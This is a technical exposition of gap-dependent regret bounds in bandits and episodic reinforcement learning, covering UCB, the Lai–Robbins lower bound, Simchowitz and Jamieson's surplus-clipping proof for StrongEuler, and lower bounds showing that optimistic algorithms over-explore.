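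A learner could also try every arm equally often and then commit to the arm with the best average. According to Slivkins, this too gives logarithmic regret if the learner knows the smallest gap Δ, since it can then pull each arm about ln K / Δ² times before committing. Without that knowledge, the best trial phase for the worst case gives regret of order K^(2/3). A learner that fixes its exploration schedule in advance explores as much on an easy problem as on a hard one. Slivkins proves that if such a learner achieves this worst-case rate, it must have regret of about Δ · K^(2/3) on every problem, up to logarithms, if the arms are in random order.

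### Where the logarithm comes from

In the UCB derivation, ln K entered through the probability of failure, which had to be as small as K⁻⁴. We can see why by keeping it fixed instead. Let δ be the probability of failure that we are prepared to accept, and replace the bonus by

```
b(n) = √( ln(4An²/δ) / (2n) )
```

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of the first n rewards of a given arm is off by more than b(n) with probability at most δ/(2An²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite (about 1.64), so the probability that any arm's average is ever off by more than its bonus is below δ. The argument from the last derivation then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops pulling a wrong arm once that arm's number of pulls n exceeds 2 ln(4An²/δ)/Δ². For two arms, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this happens after about 4,720 pulls. So with probability at least 99%, regret never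 exceeds about 472, a bound that does not depend on K.

In the other 1% of runs, the best arm may give low rewards at first, and its index can then fall below the other arm's mean. The learner stops pulling the best arm. Its bonus changes only when the learner pulls it, so its index never recovers, and the learner loses 0.1 in every round from then on. If this happened in 1% of runs, expected regret would grow by 0.001 per round and reach 100,000 by K = 10⁸. The true probability may be well below 1%, but it doesn't depend on K, so expected regret still grows linearly.

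A learner that wants low expected regret must therefore accept less risk the longer it plays. Leaving out the smaller factors inside the logarithm, the two costs for one wrong arm are

```
δ · ΔK  +  (2/Δ) · ln(1/δ)
```

The first term is the expected regret from settling on the wrong arm, and the second is the regret from the pulls needed for confidence 1 − δ. Their sum is smallest at δ = 2/(Δ²K), so the probability of failure should fall like 1/K. The second term then becomes (2/Δ) · ln(Δ²K/2). The logarithm appears because each additional pull lowers the probability of error by a constant factor, so reducing it to 1/K takes on the order of ln K pulls.

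The index of Auer and colleagues has the same effect without needing a value of K. The ln t in their bonus slowly raises the index of a neglected arm, so the learner keeps trying it again, at longer and longer intervals.

A regret bound that holds with a fixed probability is different from a bound on expected regret. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove the first kind for MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most an expression in the gaps times ln(MT/δ), where M = (SAH)² and T is the number of steps. This bound grows with T even when δ is fixed, unlike the bandit bound above. To bound expected regret, they set δ = 1/T. Regret can never exceed T, so the cases where the bound fails add at most 1 to expected regret, and the logarithm becomes ln(MT²), which is at most twice ln(MT). The learner has to know T in advance to set δ this way, and Simchowitz and Jamieson leave a version without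 that requirement to future work.

### Why no consistent algorithm can do better

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that the logarithm is unavoidable. Any such theorem has to exclude some algorithms, because a learner that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. The theorem therefore covers consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of K on every problem in the class considered. If rewards are 0 or 1, every consistent algorithm satisfies

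```
liminf_{K→∞}  E[Regret(K)] / ln K  ≥  Σ_{a: Δ(a) > 0}  Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ*)

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
```

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one reward provides, on average, that an arm's mean is p rather than q. For means of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.0204, so a consistent learner must eventually pull the worse arm about ln K / 0.0204 ≈ 49 ln K times.

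To prove the bound, we compare two problems that are hard to tell apart. In the original problem, arm a is worse than the best arm. The modified problem raises the mean of a to slightly above μ*, which makes a the best arm. The other arms are unchanged, so the learner can tell the two problems apart only by pulling a. Suppose it pulls a only n times in the original problem. With probability about exp(−n · kl), the modified problem produces rewards that look like those of the original. The learner then pulls a only n times again, and because a is now the best arm, the learner loses a fixed amount in nearly all of the K rounds. Its regret in the modified problem is therefore at least of order K · exp(−n · kl).

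If n were half of ln K / kl, the expected regret on the modified problem would be of order √K. For any fixed fraction below one, it would be some positive power of K, and the algorithm would not be consistent. So n must be at least about ln K / kl, which is about 677 pulls for K = 10⁶ and means of 0.5 and 0.6. A learner that made half as many pulls would mistake the modified problem for the original in about one run in a thousand, and in each of those runs it would lose reward in almost every one of the million rounds.

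This technique is called a change of measure, since it computes the probability of the same data under two different problems. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, reduced it to a single inequality. For any quantity Z between 0 and 1 that can be computed from the learner's data,

```
Σ_a E[N(a)] · KL(a, a′)  ≥  kl( E[Z], E′[Z] )
```

Here E and E′ are averages in the original and the modified problem, N(a) is the number of pulls of arm a, and KL(a, a′) is the divergence between the arm's rewards in the two problems, which is zero for every arm except the one that changed. Garivier and colleagues take Z to be the fraction of rounds in which the learner pulls the changed arm. A consistent learner makes this fraction close to 0 in the original problem, where the arm is bad. In the modified problem, where the arm is best, the fraction differs from 1 by at most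 K^(α−1) for large K, where α can be any small positive number. The right side is then at least about (1 − α) ln K, and dividing by the changed arm's divergence gives the minimum number of pulls.

The Lai–Robbins lower bound on regret grows at the same rate as the regret of UCB. In the example with means 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is about 4.9 ln K and the UCB upper bound is 80 ln K. The factor of 16 between them comes from weaknesses in the simple UCB rule and its analysis. Auer and colleagues give a more complicated rule that brings the leading constant from 8/Δ arbitrarily close to 1/(2Δ), which is 5 here. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the best possible constant is 2/Δ for each suboptimal action. Lattimore (2018) calls a strategy asymptotically optimal if its regret divided by ln K converges to the sum of 2/Δ over the suboptimal actions.

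The logarithm is thus unavoidable here, whereas Zamir and colleagues could remove it from the leading term of the worst-case rate. The corresponding lower bound for an MDP is more complicated, because the learner must also reach a state before it can test an action there. Tirinzoni and colleagues express this bound as the solution of an optimisation problem.

### How the two rates fit together

The √K lower bound for bandits holds for every algorithm, and the ln K / Δ upper bound holds for UCB on every problem, so they can't contradict each other. To see how they fit, take two arms with gap Δ. The learner can never lose more than Δ per round, so up to small terms

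```
E[Regret(K)] ≤ min( ΔK, 8 ln K / Δ )
```

For K = 10⁶ this gives the following values.

| Gap Δ | ΔK | 8 ln K / Δ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 221 | 221 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,105 | 1,105 |
| 0.0105 | 10,500 | 10,526 | 10,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 110,524 | 1,000 |

With a large gap, the learner soon recognises the wrong arm. With a very small gap it may never do so, but then its mistakes cost almost nothing. The worst gap is in between, where the two expressions are equal:

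```
ΔK = 8 ln K / Δ    →    Δ = √(8 ln K / K)    →    regret ≤ √(8 K ln K)
```

The logarithmic bound implies a bound of order √K, up to a logarithmic factor, on every two-armed problem. Slivkins extends this to A arms by choosing a threshold ε. Arms with gaps up to ε contribute at most εK regret together, and each of the others contributes at most about 8 ln K / ε. Setting ε = √(8A ln K / K) makes the two totals equal, and they sum to 2√(8AK ln K). The same UCB rule satisfies both bounds, so the learner doesn't need to know which regime it is in.

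The extra factor of √(ln K) comes from using ln K where ln(Δ²K) would do, as in the calculation of the best δ. *Bandit theory, part I* gives a lower bound for two arms of about ln(Δ²K)/Δ. If we write Δ = x/√K, this expression equals √K · (2 ln x)/x. It is largest at x = e, where it is about 0.74√K, so the worst gap is of order 1/√K and gives regret of order √K without a logarithm. With A arms, the lower bound that Garivier and colleagues cite is

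```
(1/20) · min( √(AK), K )
```

The two rates differ only because the worst gap depends on K, as it does in the construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues. The logarithmic rate applies when the problem stays the same while K grows. For example, a gap of Δ = 0.0105 is nearly the worst one for a million rounds, but at K = 10¹⁰ its regret bound is 8 ln K / Δ ≈ 17,500, compared with √K = 100,000.

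On any one problem, then, regret first grows in proportion to K and flattens only later. For Δ = 0.1, the two expressions in the minimum cross at about 7,100 rounds. Garivier and colleagues proved that every reasonable algorithm has an initial linear phase, when it pulls all arms about equally often because it doesn't yet have enough data to distinguish them. They also simulated Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw, on six arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05. Regret started linear and stayed well below the Lai–Robbins curve throughout the simulation. This is consistent with the theorem, which only concerns the limit of large K, and they showed that the lower bound at finite K has a negative correction of order ln ln K. They warn that applications may often never reach the logarithmic phase, especially with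 many arms.

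## Why is the proof harder when actions have later consequences?

A bandit learner stops pulling a wrong arm once it has pulled that arm often enough. In an MDP, a learner can keep taking a wrong action much longer, because its estimates for the states that action leads to can still be poor after many tries.

Suppose that a2 in example A leads to one of 100 states like w, each with probability 1/100. Its gap at the start is still 0.3. For K = 10⁶, the bandit argument allows at most 8 ln K / 0.3² ≈ 1,228 pulls of an arm with this gap. But after 1,228 tries of a2, the learner has tried each of the 200 actions in the later states only about six times. The bonus √(2 ln K / n) is then about 2.1, which is more than the whole range of the rewards. The learner can't yet rule out that these states are worth close to 1, so a2 can still look better than a1, which is worth 0.9. Trying each of the 200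 later actions 1,228 times would be enough to rule this out, but that takes about 245,600 tries of a2.

Earlier proofs of logarithmic regret for MDPs, which mostly concern problems without episodes, avoided this difficulty by assuming conditions under which the learner explores the whole MDP fairly evenly, as Simchowitz and Jamieson recount. One is ergodicity, which roughly means that every policy keeps returning to every state. Another is a small diameter, where the diameter is the expected number of steps needed to travel by the fastest route between the two states that are furthest apart. Under such conditions, all the later values eventually become accurate, and each decision then resembles a bandit problem. However, the resulting regret bound grows with the diameter or a similar quantity, so a single state that is hard to reach can make it very large. Some of these bounds also apply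 only after a number of steps that may be exponentially large.

An episodic MDP need not satisfy any such condition. A good learner soon avoids a state like w, which it can reach only by a wrong action, so its estimates there stay poor forever. Simchowitz and Jamieson's 2019 proof allows for this. They bound the total amount by which the learner overestimates the policies it plays, rather than working out when it stops taking a wrong action.

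### Optimistic algorithms

An algorithm is optimistic if, before each episode, it computes an overestimate Q̄_h(s, a) ≥ Q*_h(s, a) for every state, action and step, and then takes the action with the highest overestimate in each state it reaches. We write V̄_h(s) for the highest overestimate in state s at step h. In practice, algorithms guarantee the inequality only with high probability.

UCBVI and its relatives are model-based, which means that they estimate the rewards and transitions and then plan with the estimates. With unchanging transitions, the learner keeps one count n(s, a) of its visits to each state-action pair. With estimated rewards r̂ and transitions P̂, it works backwards from the last step:

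```
Q̄_h(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ_s' P̂(s' | s, a) · V̄_{h+1}(s') + bonus_h(s, a)
V̄_h(s)    = max over a of Q̄_h(s, a)
```

The bonus has to cover the error in the estimated average of the next state's value. That value can be as large as H, so by Hoeffding's inequality a bonus of order H · √(log(SAHK/δ) / n(s, a)) is enough. This bonus gives regret of order √(H²SAT), which is √H times the minimax rate for unchanging transitions. Better algorithms estimate the variance of the next state's value and use a smaller bonus where the variance is small.

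Optimism is useful because of a short chain of inequalities. If a* is an optimal action in s, then

```
V*_h(s) = Q*_h(s, a*) ≤ Q̄_h(s, a*) ≤ V̄_h(s)
```

The loss of the policy π played in an episode is therefore at most V̄_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1), the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. This bound doesn't include errors about policies that the learner doesn't play, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the learner visits every state. Whenever the learner plays a policy that it overestimates, it collects data about that policy.

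### The surplus

To find out where an overestimate comes from, Simchowitz and Jamieson split it into surpluses. The surplus is the overestimation that the algorithm adds at one state, action and step:

```
surplus_h(s, a) = Q̄_h(s, a) − [ r(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · V̄_{h+1}(s') ]
```

The bracket contains the true reward and the true transitions, but the learner's own overestimates of the next state's value. Overestimates of later values therefore appear on both sides of the minus sign and cancel. The preprint of their paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before the last sum. Dann and colleagues give the definition as written here.

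For a model-based algorithm, substituting the formula for Q̄ gives

```
surplus_h(s, a) = [ r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) ] + Σ_s' [ P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a) ] · V̄_{h+1}(s') + bonus_h(s, a)
```

All three parts shrink as the learner visits (s, a) more often, so the surplus behaves much like the bonus of a bandit arm.

The original example A, where a2 always leads to w, shows the difference between an overestimate and a surplus. Suppose the learner already knows the transitions, and its highest overestimates are 0.92 in u and 0.95 in w, both for b1. Then Q̄_1(start, a1) = 0.92 and Q̄_1(start, a2) = 0.95, so the learner takes a2, which has a gap of 0.3. The surplus of a2 is 0.95 − (0 + 0.95) = 0. The mistake comes entirely from b1 in w, whose surplus is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

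The surpluses add up along an episode in the same way as the gaps. If π takes action a in s, then V̄_h(s) = Q̄_h(s, a), and subtracting Bellman's equation for π from the definition of the surplus gives

```
V̄_h(s) − V^π_h(s) = surplus_h(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · [ V̄_{h+1}(s') − V^π_{h+1}(s') ]
```

Repeating this to the end of the episode and combining it with optimism, we get

```
V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1) ≤ E_π [ surplus_1(s_1, a_1) + … + surplus_H(s_H, a_H) ]
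```

Regret is therefore at most the sum of all surpluses, each weighted by the probability that the learner visits that state and action at that step. In the example, the loss of 0.3 is below 0 + 0.35.

### What the surpluses prove without the gaps

If the surplus at every state-action pair is at most C/√n after n visits, then N visits to a pair add at most 2C√N to the sum of surpluses. With SA pairs and T visits in total, this sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so regret is at most 2C√(SAT). This is the outline of the standard proof of a worst-case bound.

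The same calculation can't give a logarithmic bound, because it also includes the surpluses of optimal actions. A good learner takes optimal actions in nearly every episode, and these surpluses add up to order √T even if it never makes another mistake. Optimal actions contribute nothing to the exact formula for regret in terms of gaps, but to use it we need to know how often the learner takes suboptimal actions.

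A wrong action's own surplus doesn't settle this. If the learner takes a in s, then Q̄_h(s, a) is at least V*_h(s), which is Δ_h(s, a) higher than Q*_h(s, a). Writing out both Q-values gives

```
Δ_h(s, a) ≤ surplus_h(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · [ V̄_{h+1}(s') − V*_{h+1}(s') ]
```

Chen, Zhou and colleagues explain that the bandit counting argument would apply directly if the surplus were the only term on the right-hand side. The second term, which is at most the expected sum of all later surpluses, prevents this.

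### Clipping

Simchowitz and Jamieson combine the two approaches by clipping, which replaces a surplus by zero when it lies below a threshold:

```
clip[x | θ] = x if x ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise
```

Clipping happens only in the proof. The algorithm doesn't know the gaps and doesn't change its estimates. Their Proposition 3.1 applies to the policy π that any optimistic algorithm plays in any one episode:

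```
V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1) ≤ 2e · E_π [ Σ_h clip[ surplus_h(s_h, a_h) | θ_h(s_h, a_h) ] ]

θ_h(s, a) = max( Δ_min / (2H), Δ_h(s, a) / (4H) )
```

where e ≈ 2.718. So if we ignore every surplus below the threshold, the remaining ones still account for the loss, up to a factor of about 5.4. The proof first clips all surpluses at Δ_min/(2H), and then raises the threshold for wrong actions.

**Clipping everything at Δ_min/(2H).** Let L_h(s) = V*_h(s) − V^π_h(s) be the loss of π from step h onward, as before, and let D_h(s) be the expected sum of the clipped surpluses over the same steps. Before clipping, the surpluses sum to at least L_h(s), by optimism. Clipping lowers each of them by less than Δ_min/(2H), and there are at most H, so

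```
D_h(s) ≥ L_h(s) − Δ_min / 2
```

When π takes its first wrong action in an episode, at step h in state s, its loss from there on is at least the gap of that action, and hence at least Δ_min. Subtracting Δ_min/2 removes at most half of this loss, so D_h(s) ≥ L_h(s)/2. Before step h, π has lost nothing, and clipped surpluses are never negative, so the earlier ones can only add to the left side. Averaging over all episodes that π might produce gives D_1(s_1) ≥ L_1(s_1)/2.

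This step lets the proof ignore small surpluses at optimal actions. With H = 20 and Δ_min = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0025. If all surpluses are below it, the learner overestimates its policy's value by less than 0.05 in total. Choosing a suboptimal action would require an overestimate of at least 0.1, so the policy makes no mistakes in any state it can reach.

**Raising the threshold for wrong actions.** Suppose π takes a wrong action a in s at step h. Let c be the clipped surplus there, and let F be the expected sum of clipped surpluses at later steps, so D_h(s) = c + F. The inequality from the first part gives c + F ≥ L_h(s)/2 ≥ Δ_h(s, a)/2. So either c is at least Δ_h(s, a)/(4H), or F is large.

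If c is at least Δ_h(s, a)/(4H), we keep it. This typically happens when the learner has not yet visited (s, a) often enough. If c is smaller, then it is less than a fraction 1/(2H) of c + F. Solving for c gives

```
c ≤ F / (2H − 1) ≤ F / H
```

We can then drop c and multiply the later surpluses by 1 + 1/H to make up for it. This moves the surplus to the later states that caused the mistake, where the learner still has something to learn. In example A, those are the states reached after a2.

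The factor can apply once at every step, so the product over a whole episode is at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below e for every H. Multiplying e by the 2 from the first part gives the 2e in the proposition. The bound stays small because the threshold includes H. For H = 20, it is about 2.65. If we kept only surpluses above Δ_h(s, a)/4, the same argument would give a factor of 2 per step, or about a million over 20 steps.

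Dann and colleagues later proved a version of the proposition with the higher threshold Δ_h(s, a)/4 for wrong actions and without the growing factor. Their proof compares totals over the whole episode instead of arguing step by step. From the first wrong action onward, the expected sum of the surpluses is at least the loss L_1(s_1), and the expected sum of the gaps equals this loss. Subtracting a quarter of the gap from the surplus at each of these steps therefore removes a quarter of the loss in total. Also subtracting Δ_min/(2H) at each step removes at most half of the loss, so at least a quarter remains. Any surplus that was below either amount is now negative, so clipping it to zero can only increase the sum. The loss is therefore at most four times the expected sum of the clipped surpluses.

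### When the next state doesn't depend on the action

Simchowitz and Jamieson could themselves use the threshold Δ_h(s, a)/4 in one special case, which they call a contextual bandit. There, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the current state or action. Overestimates of later values then raise the estimates for all actions in a state equally and can't change their order. If the learner prefers a to the optimal action a*, the surpluses must make up for the whole gap:

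```
Δ_h(s, a) ≤ surplus_h(s, a) − surplus_h(s, a*)
```

The argument could fail if the last term were negative. An algorithm is strongly optimistic if its surpluses are never negative, and it then satisfies Δ_h(s, a) ≤ surplus_h(s, a), just as in a bandit. Strong optimism implies optimism but isn't necessary for logarithmic regret. It is used here only to get a better bound in this special case.

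### From bonuses to H³/Δ

What remains is to add up the surpluses that survive clipping. StrongEuler, the algorithm that Simchowitz and Jamieson analyse, has surpluses that satisfy

```
0 ≤ surplus_h(s, a) ≤ constant · √( Var_h(s, a) · log(Mn/δ) / n ) + smaller terms
```

with probability at least 1 − δ/2, where n = n(s, a) and M is a power of SAH. Var_h(s, a) is the variance of the reward plus the variance of V*_{h+1} at the next state. It is at most of order H².

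Take one state-action pair, write L for the logarithm and leave out the constant, so the surplus at the nth visit is at most √(H²L/n). This falls below a threshold θ after N = H²L/θ² visits, and later visits add nothing. The visits up to then add at most

```
Σ_{n=1..N} √(H²L/n) ≤ 2 · √(H²L · N) = 2H²L / θ
```

As in the bandit, the number of visits is proportional to 1/θ², but the total only to 1/θ, because the average surplus over these visits is just 2θ. The two thresholds give

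```
wrong action:    θ = Δ / (4H)       →   8H³L / Δ
optimal action:  θ = Δ_min / (2H)   →   4H³L / Δ_min
```

Two of the three factors of H come from the variance, and the third comes from the threshold. For H = 10, Δ = 0.5 and L = 20, the threshold for the wrong action is 0.0125. The action's surplus falls below that threshold after 12.8 million visits, and its clipped surpluses add up to at most 320,000. Without clipping, the bound on the sum would reach 2.8 million after a billion visits and keep growing.

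Because the learner pools its visits over all steps, the Δ in the first line is the stage-independent gap Δ(s, a). If a is optimal in s at even one step, this gap is zero, so the second line applies.

The sum does not yet give the regret bound, because the proposition weights each surplus by the probability of a visit, whereas the surplus shrinks with the number of actual visits. In an unlucky run, the learner could rarely visit a pair even though the expected number of visits is high. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the actual number of visits to every pair is at least a quarter of the expected number, once the expected number exceeds a multiple of H log(M/δ). From then on, the proof can replace actual visits with expected visits and lose only a constant factor. For earlier visits, it uses the largest possible surplus.

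Chen, Zhou and colleagues found a way to add up the surpluses at wrong actions without clipping them. They sum the inequality between a gap and the later surpluses over all visits. Each surplus then counts at most H times, once for each step up to its own. Leaving out smaller terms and surpluses at optimal actions,

```
Σ Δ_h(s, a) · n_h(s, a) ≤ H · R,    where R = Σ √( Var_h(s, a) · n_h(s, a) · L )
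```

and n_h(s, a) is the number of visits at step h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R² is at most the left side times the sum of Var_h(s, a) · L / Δ_h(s, a). So R² ≤ H · R · Σ Var · L/Δ, and dividing by R gives a bound of order Σ H³L/Δ again. Optimal actions still need clipping. By giving more weight to visits with high variance, they also reduced H³ to H².

### StrongEuler and its regret bound

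StrongEuler modifies EULER, which Andrea Zanette and Emma Brunskill published in 2019. EULER adds one bonus for the uncertain rewards and another for the uncertain transitions, both based on estimated variances. StrongEuler adds a third bonus that makes it strongly optimistic. It also replaces the log T in EULER's bonuses with the logarithm of the number of visits to the state-action pair. Keeping log T in every bonus could make regret grow like (log T)² instead of log T.

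Corollary 2.1 of Simchowitz and Jamieson gives its regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of episodes K, regret is at most a universal constant times

```
  Σ_{(s,a) ∈ Z_sub} H³/Δ(s, a) · log(MT/δ)
+ |Z_opt| · H³/Δ_min · log(MT/δ)
+ H⁴SA · max(S, H) · log(MH/Δ_min) · log(MT/δ)
```

where M = (SAH)², and Z_sub and Z_opt are sets of state-action pairs, as defined in the same paper. Choosing δ = 1/T turns this into a logarithmic bound on expected regret.

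The first term sums over wrong actions and has the form of the bandit bound with an extra factor of H³. The second comes from the surpluses at optimal actions. Since the proof clips them only at Δ_min/(2H), each optimal state-action pair adds as much to the bound as a wrong action with the smallest gap in the problem. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that optimistic algorithms of the usual kind can't avoid such a term.

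The third is the burn-in term, which comes from the smaller terms in the surplus bound. The learner multiplies its estimated transitions by V̄, not by V*, so the error in the transitions is multiplied by the error in V̄. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n. The sum of 1/n over N visits grows only like ln N, so the smallest gap enters this term only through a logarithm. The dependence on the size of the problem is much worse, partly because V̄ is computed from the same data as the transitions, so a safe bound has to allow for errors in the probabilities of all S next states.

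The table shows the three terms for a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, omitting the constant and the common factor log(MT/δ). Each state has one optimal action, which is the same at every step, so Z_opt has 10 pairs and Z_sub has 40. All gaps are 0.1 in the second column, and the third column changes one of them to 0.001.

| Term | All gaps 0.1 | One gap 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 3.2 million | 11.1 million |
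| Optimal actions | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Burn-in | 3.1 billion | 3.8 billion |

A single small gap makes the second term a hundred times larger, because it affects all ten optimal pairs. The burn-in term is by far the largest in both cases and hardly changes.

The bound depends less on the horizon H in some easier problems. If the total reward of an episode is at most about 1, the variance is bounded by a constant instead of H², and H³ becomes H in the first two terms. The same is true of contextual bandits, where the higher threshold for wrong actions also removes the last H from the first term and leaves the bandit bound Σ 1/Δ(s, a) · log(MT/δ).

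Little of this proof is specific to StrongEuler, because Proposition 3.1 applies to every optimistic algorithm and only the bound on the surpluses depends on the choice of bonus. To analyse another model-based algorithm, we would prove a surplus bound for it and follow the remaining steps. Q-learning with bonuses is also optimistic, but it doesn't estimate the transitions and its surpluses have a more complicated structure, so Simchowitz and Jamieson left it to future work. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, prove a gap-dependent bound for the optimistic model-based algorithm MVP in problems where the available actions change from episode to episode, as when a shop's recommender system can't suggest out-of-stock items. They replace Δ_min with a trimmed version so that rare episodes with very small gaps don't dominate the bound.

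### Between the logarithm and the square root

Corollary 2.1 is a poor guide when some gaps are tiny compared with the number of episodes, since 1/Δ_min can then exceed any regret that the learner could suffer. Theorem 2.4 of Simchowitz and Jamieson repairs this. For any ε > 0, let Z_sub(ε) be the set of pairs in Z_sub with a gap below ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of StrongEuler is at most a constant times

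```
  √( |Z_sub(ε)| · HT · log T · log(MT/δ) )  +  Σ_{(s,a) ∈ Z_sub, Δ(s,a) ≥ ε} H³/Δ(s, a) · log(MT/δ)
+ min( √( |Z_opt| · HT · log T · log(MT/δ) ),  |Z_opt| · H³/Δ_min · log(MT/δ) )
+ burn-in term
```

This is true for every ε at once, so we can choose the one that gives the smallest bound. The algorithm needs neither ε nor the gaps.

For state-action pairs with large gaps, the proof uses the clipped sum. For pairs with small gaps, clipping removes too little to be useful, so the proof leaves their surpluses unclipped and uses the worst-case calculation. For optimal pairs, it uses whichever method gives the smaller bound. Slivkins separates bandit arms by a threshold in the same way, but bounds the regret from arms with small gaps directly by εK.

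The worst-case bound has HT under the square root because the variances at the separate steps of an episode add up to at most H². This follows from the law of total variance, since the reward of a whole episode varies by at most H and so has variance at most H². Over K episodes the variances sum to at most KH² = HT, whereas bounding each one separately by H² would give H²T. This argument needs the variance under the policy that the learner is playing, not the optimal one, so Simchowitz and Jamieson prove a surplus bound that contains the smaller of the two variances.

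Since Z_sub(ε) and Z_opt have at most SA pairs each, choosing a large ε gives regret of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms, plus the burn-in term. This is the minimax rate for unchanging transitions. StrongEuler thus satisfies both the worst-case and logarithmic bounds, as UCB does in the bandit problem.

Theorem 2.4 also limits how much near-ties increase the regret bound. Suppose that one of the 40 wrong actions in the problem above has a gap of one billionth, and the others still have gaps of 0.1. In Corollary 2.1, the optimal pairs alone then contribute 8 · 10¹³ times a logarithm. In Theorem 2.4 with ε = 0.1, the near-tie puts one pair into Z_sub(ε), which adds √(HT) = 20√K, and the ten optimal pairs add √(10HT) ≈ 63√K. Apart from logarithms and constants, the total is about 83√K, compared with √(HSAT) ≈ 141√K for the worst-case bound.

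The bound is still very different for a near-tie than for an exact tie. If the tie were exact, Δ_min would be 0.1 and the bound would be logarithmic. With the near-tie, the term for the optimal pairs becomes logarithmic only after about |Z_opt| · H⁴/Δ_min² ≈ 1.6 · 10²⁴ episodes.

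## Why does the smallest gap add a term of its own, and can the term be removed?

StrongEuler's regret bound contains a term that the bandit bound lacks, |Z_opt| · H³/Δ_min. If only one wrong action has the smallest gap, 1/Δ_min appears just once in the sum over wrong actions. The extra term multiplies 1/Δ_min by at least S, because every state has an optimal action and |Z_opt| is therefore at least S.

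The term comes from clipping the surpluses of optimal actions, a step that Simchowitz and Jamieson describe as "rather coarse". They also constructed a small problem on which optimistic algorithms incur that much regret, so a better proof cannot remove the term for these algorithms.

### A problem that optimistic algorithms explore too much

Xu and colleagues gave a simpler version of this problem, which is example C here. An episode has two steps, and only the second gives a reward. At the start, action a1 always leads to state u, and a2 leads to one of n states w₁, …, wₙ, each with probability 1/n. In all of these states, b2 gives no reward and b1 gives a random reward, with mean 1/2 in the w states and 1/2 + Δ_min in u. So a1 is better than a2 by only Δ_min, while b1 is better than b2 by at least 1/2. With n = 100 and Δ_min = 0.05, the gaps are as follows.

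| Wrong choice | How many | Gap | Sum of 1/gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 at the start | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| b2 in u | 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| b2 in a w state | 100 | 0.50 | 200 |

The inverse gaps sum to about 222. There are 102 optimal choices, one at the start and one in each of the 101 later states, so |Z_opt|/Δ_min is 2,040.

An optimistic learner computes its estimate for a2 by bootstrapping, which means that it uses its own estimates for the next states, here the average of its overestimates for the w states. After N tries of a2, it has visited each w state about N/n times. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bonus there is 1/√(N/n) = √(n/N), so the estimate for a2 is too high by about the same amount. The learner can rule out a2 only when this falls below Δ_min:

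```
√(n/N) < Δ_min   →   N > n / Δ_min² = 100 / 0.0025 = 40,000
```

Each try of a2 costs 0.05, so the regret is about 2,000, which is the size of the extra term.

The learner could instead average the rewards it collects after a2, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. If it always plays b1 in the w states, these rewards are independent draws with mean 1/2, and the error of their average is about 1/√N. It then needs only 1/Δ_min² = 400 tries, which add 20 to the regret. It must first learn that b1 is the right action in each w state, which adds about 1/0.5 = 2 per state, or 200 in total, plus a smaller amount for the tries of a2 needed to reach those states. The total regret is close to the sum of the inverse gaps.

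| Tries of a2 | Visits to each w state | Overestimate of a2 from the bonuses | Error of the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

After 400 tries, the optimistic learner has enough data to reject a2, but it combines the data in a way that wastes most of the information. Its estimate for a single w state is still off by about 0.5. These errors are positive in some states and negative in others, so they largely cancel, and their average over 100 states is only about 0.05. The bonuses don't cancel because they are all positive. Xu and colleagues explain that Monte Carlo has to estimate the mean of one random variable, while optimistic bootstrapping has to estimate the means of S of them.

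### The lower bound for optimistic algorithms

Simchowitz and Jamieson proved the lower bound for a version of the problem in which a1 also leads to S states of its own. Their theorem covers model-based optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI, EULER and StrongEuler, and the argument extends to the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the bonuses cover the random errors with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the learner's estimate of the starting state's value converges to the true value.

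On this problem, the inverse gaps sum to about S + 1/Δ_min. Yet with probability close to 1, the regret of every such algorithm eventually reaches at least a constant times

```
S · log(1/δ) / Δ_min
```

With δ = 1/T, the choice that turns StrongEuler's guarantee into a bound on expected regret, this is of order S log T/Δ_min.

The calculation for example C assumed that every w state is overestimated by about its bonus. The proof can't assume this, because a bonus may be only just large enough, and a run of low rewards can then offset nearly all of it. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that after m visits, the overestimate in a given w state is still of order √(log(1/δ)/m) with probability at least 1/4. Once the numbers of visits are fixed, the w states behave like separate bandits, so their overestimates are independent. When S is large, at least an eighth of the w states therefore almost certainly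 have an overestimate of this size. Optimism keeps the overestimates in the other w states from being negative, so they can't cancel these.

After N tries of a2, the average overestimate is at least of order √(S log(1/δ)/N). If a learner tried a2 fewer than about S log(1/δ)/Δ_min² times in the whole run, its estimate for a2 would stay at least Δ_min above the true value of the start, which contradicts the assumption that this estimate converges. So the learner has to try a2 at least about that many times, and each try adds Δ_min to the regret.

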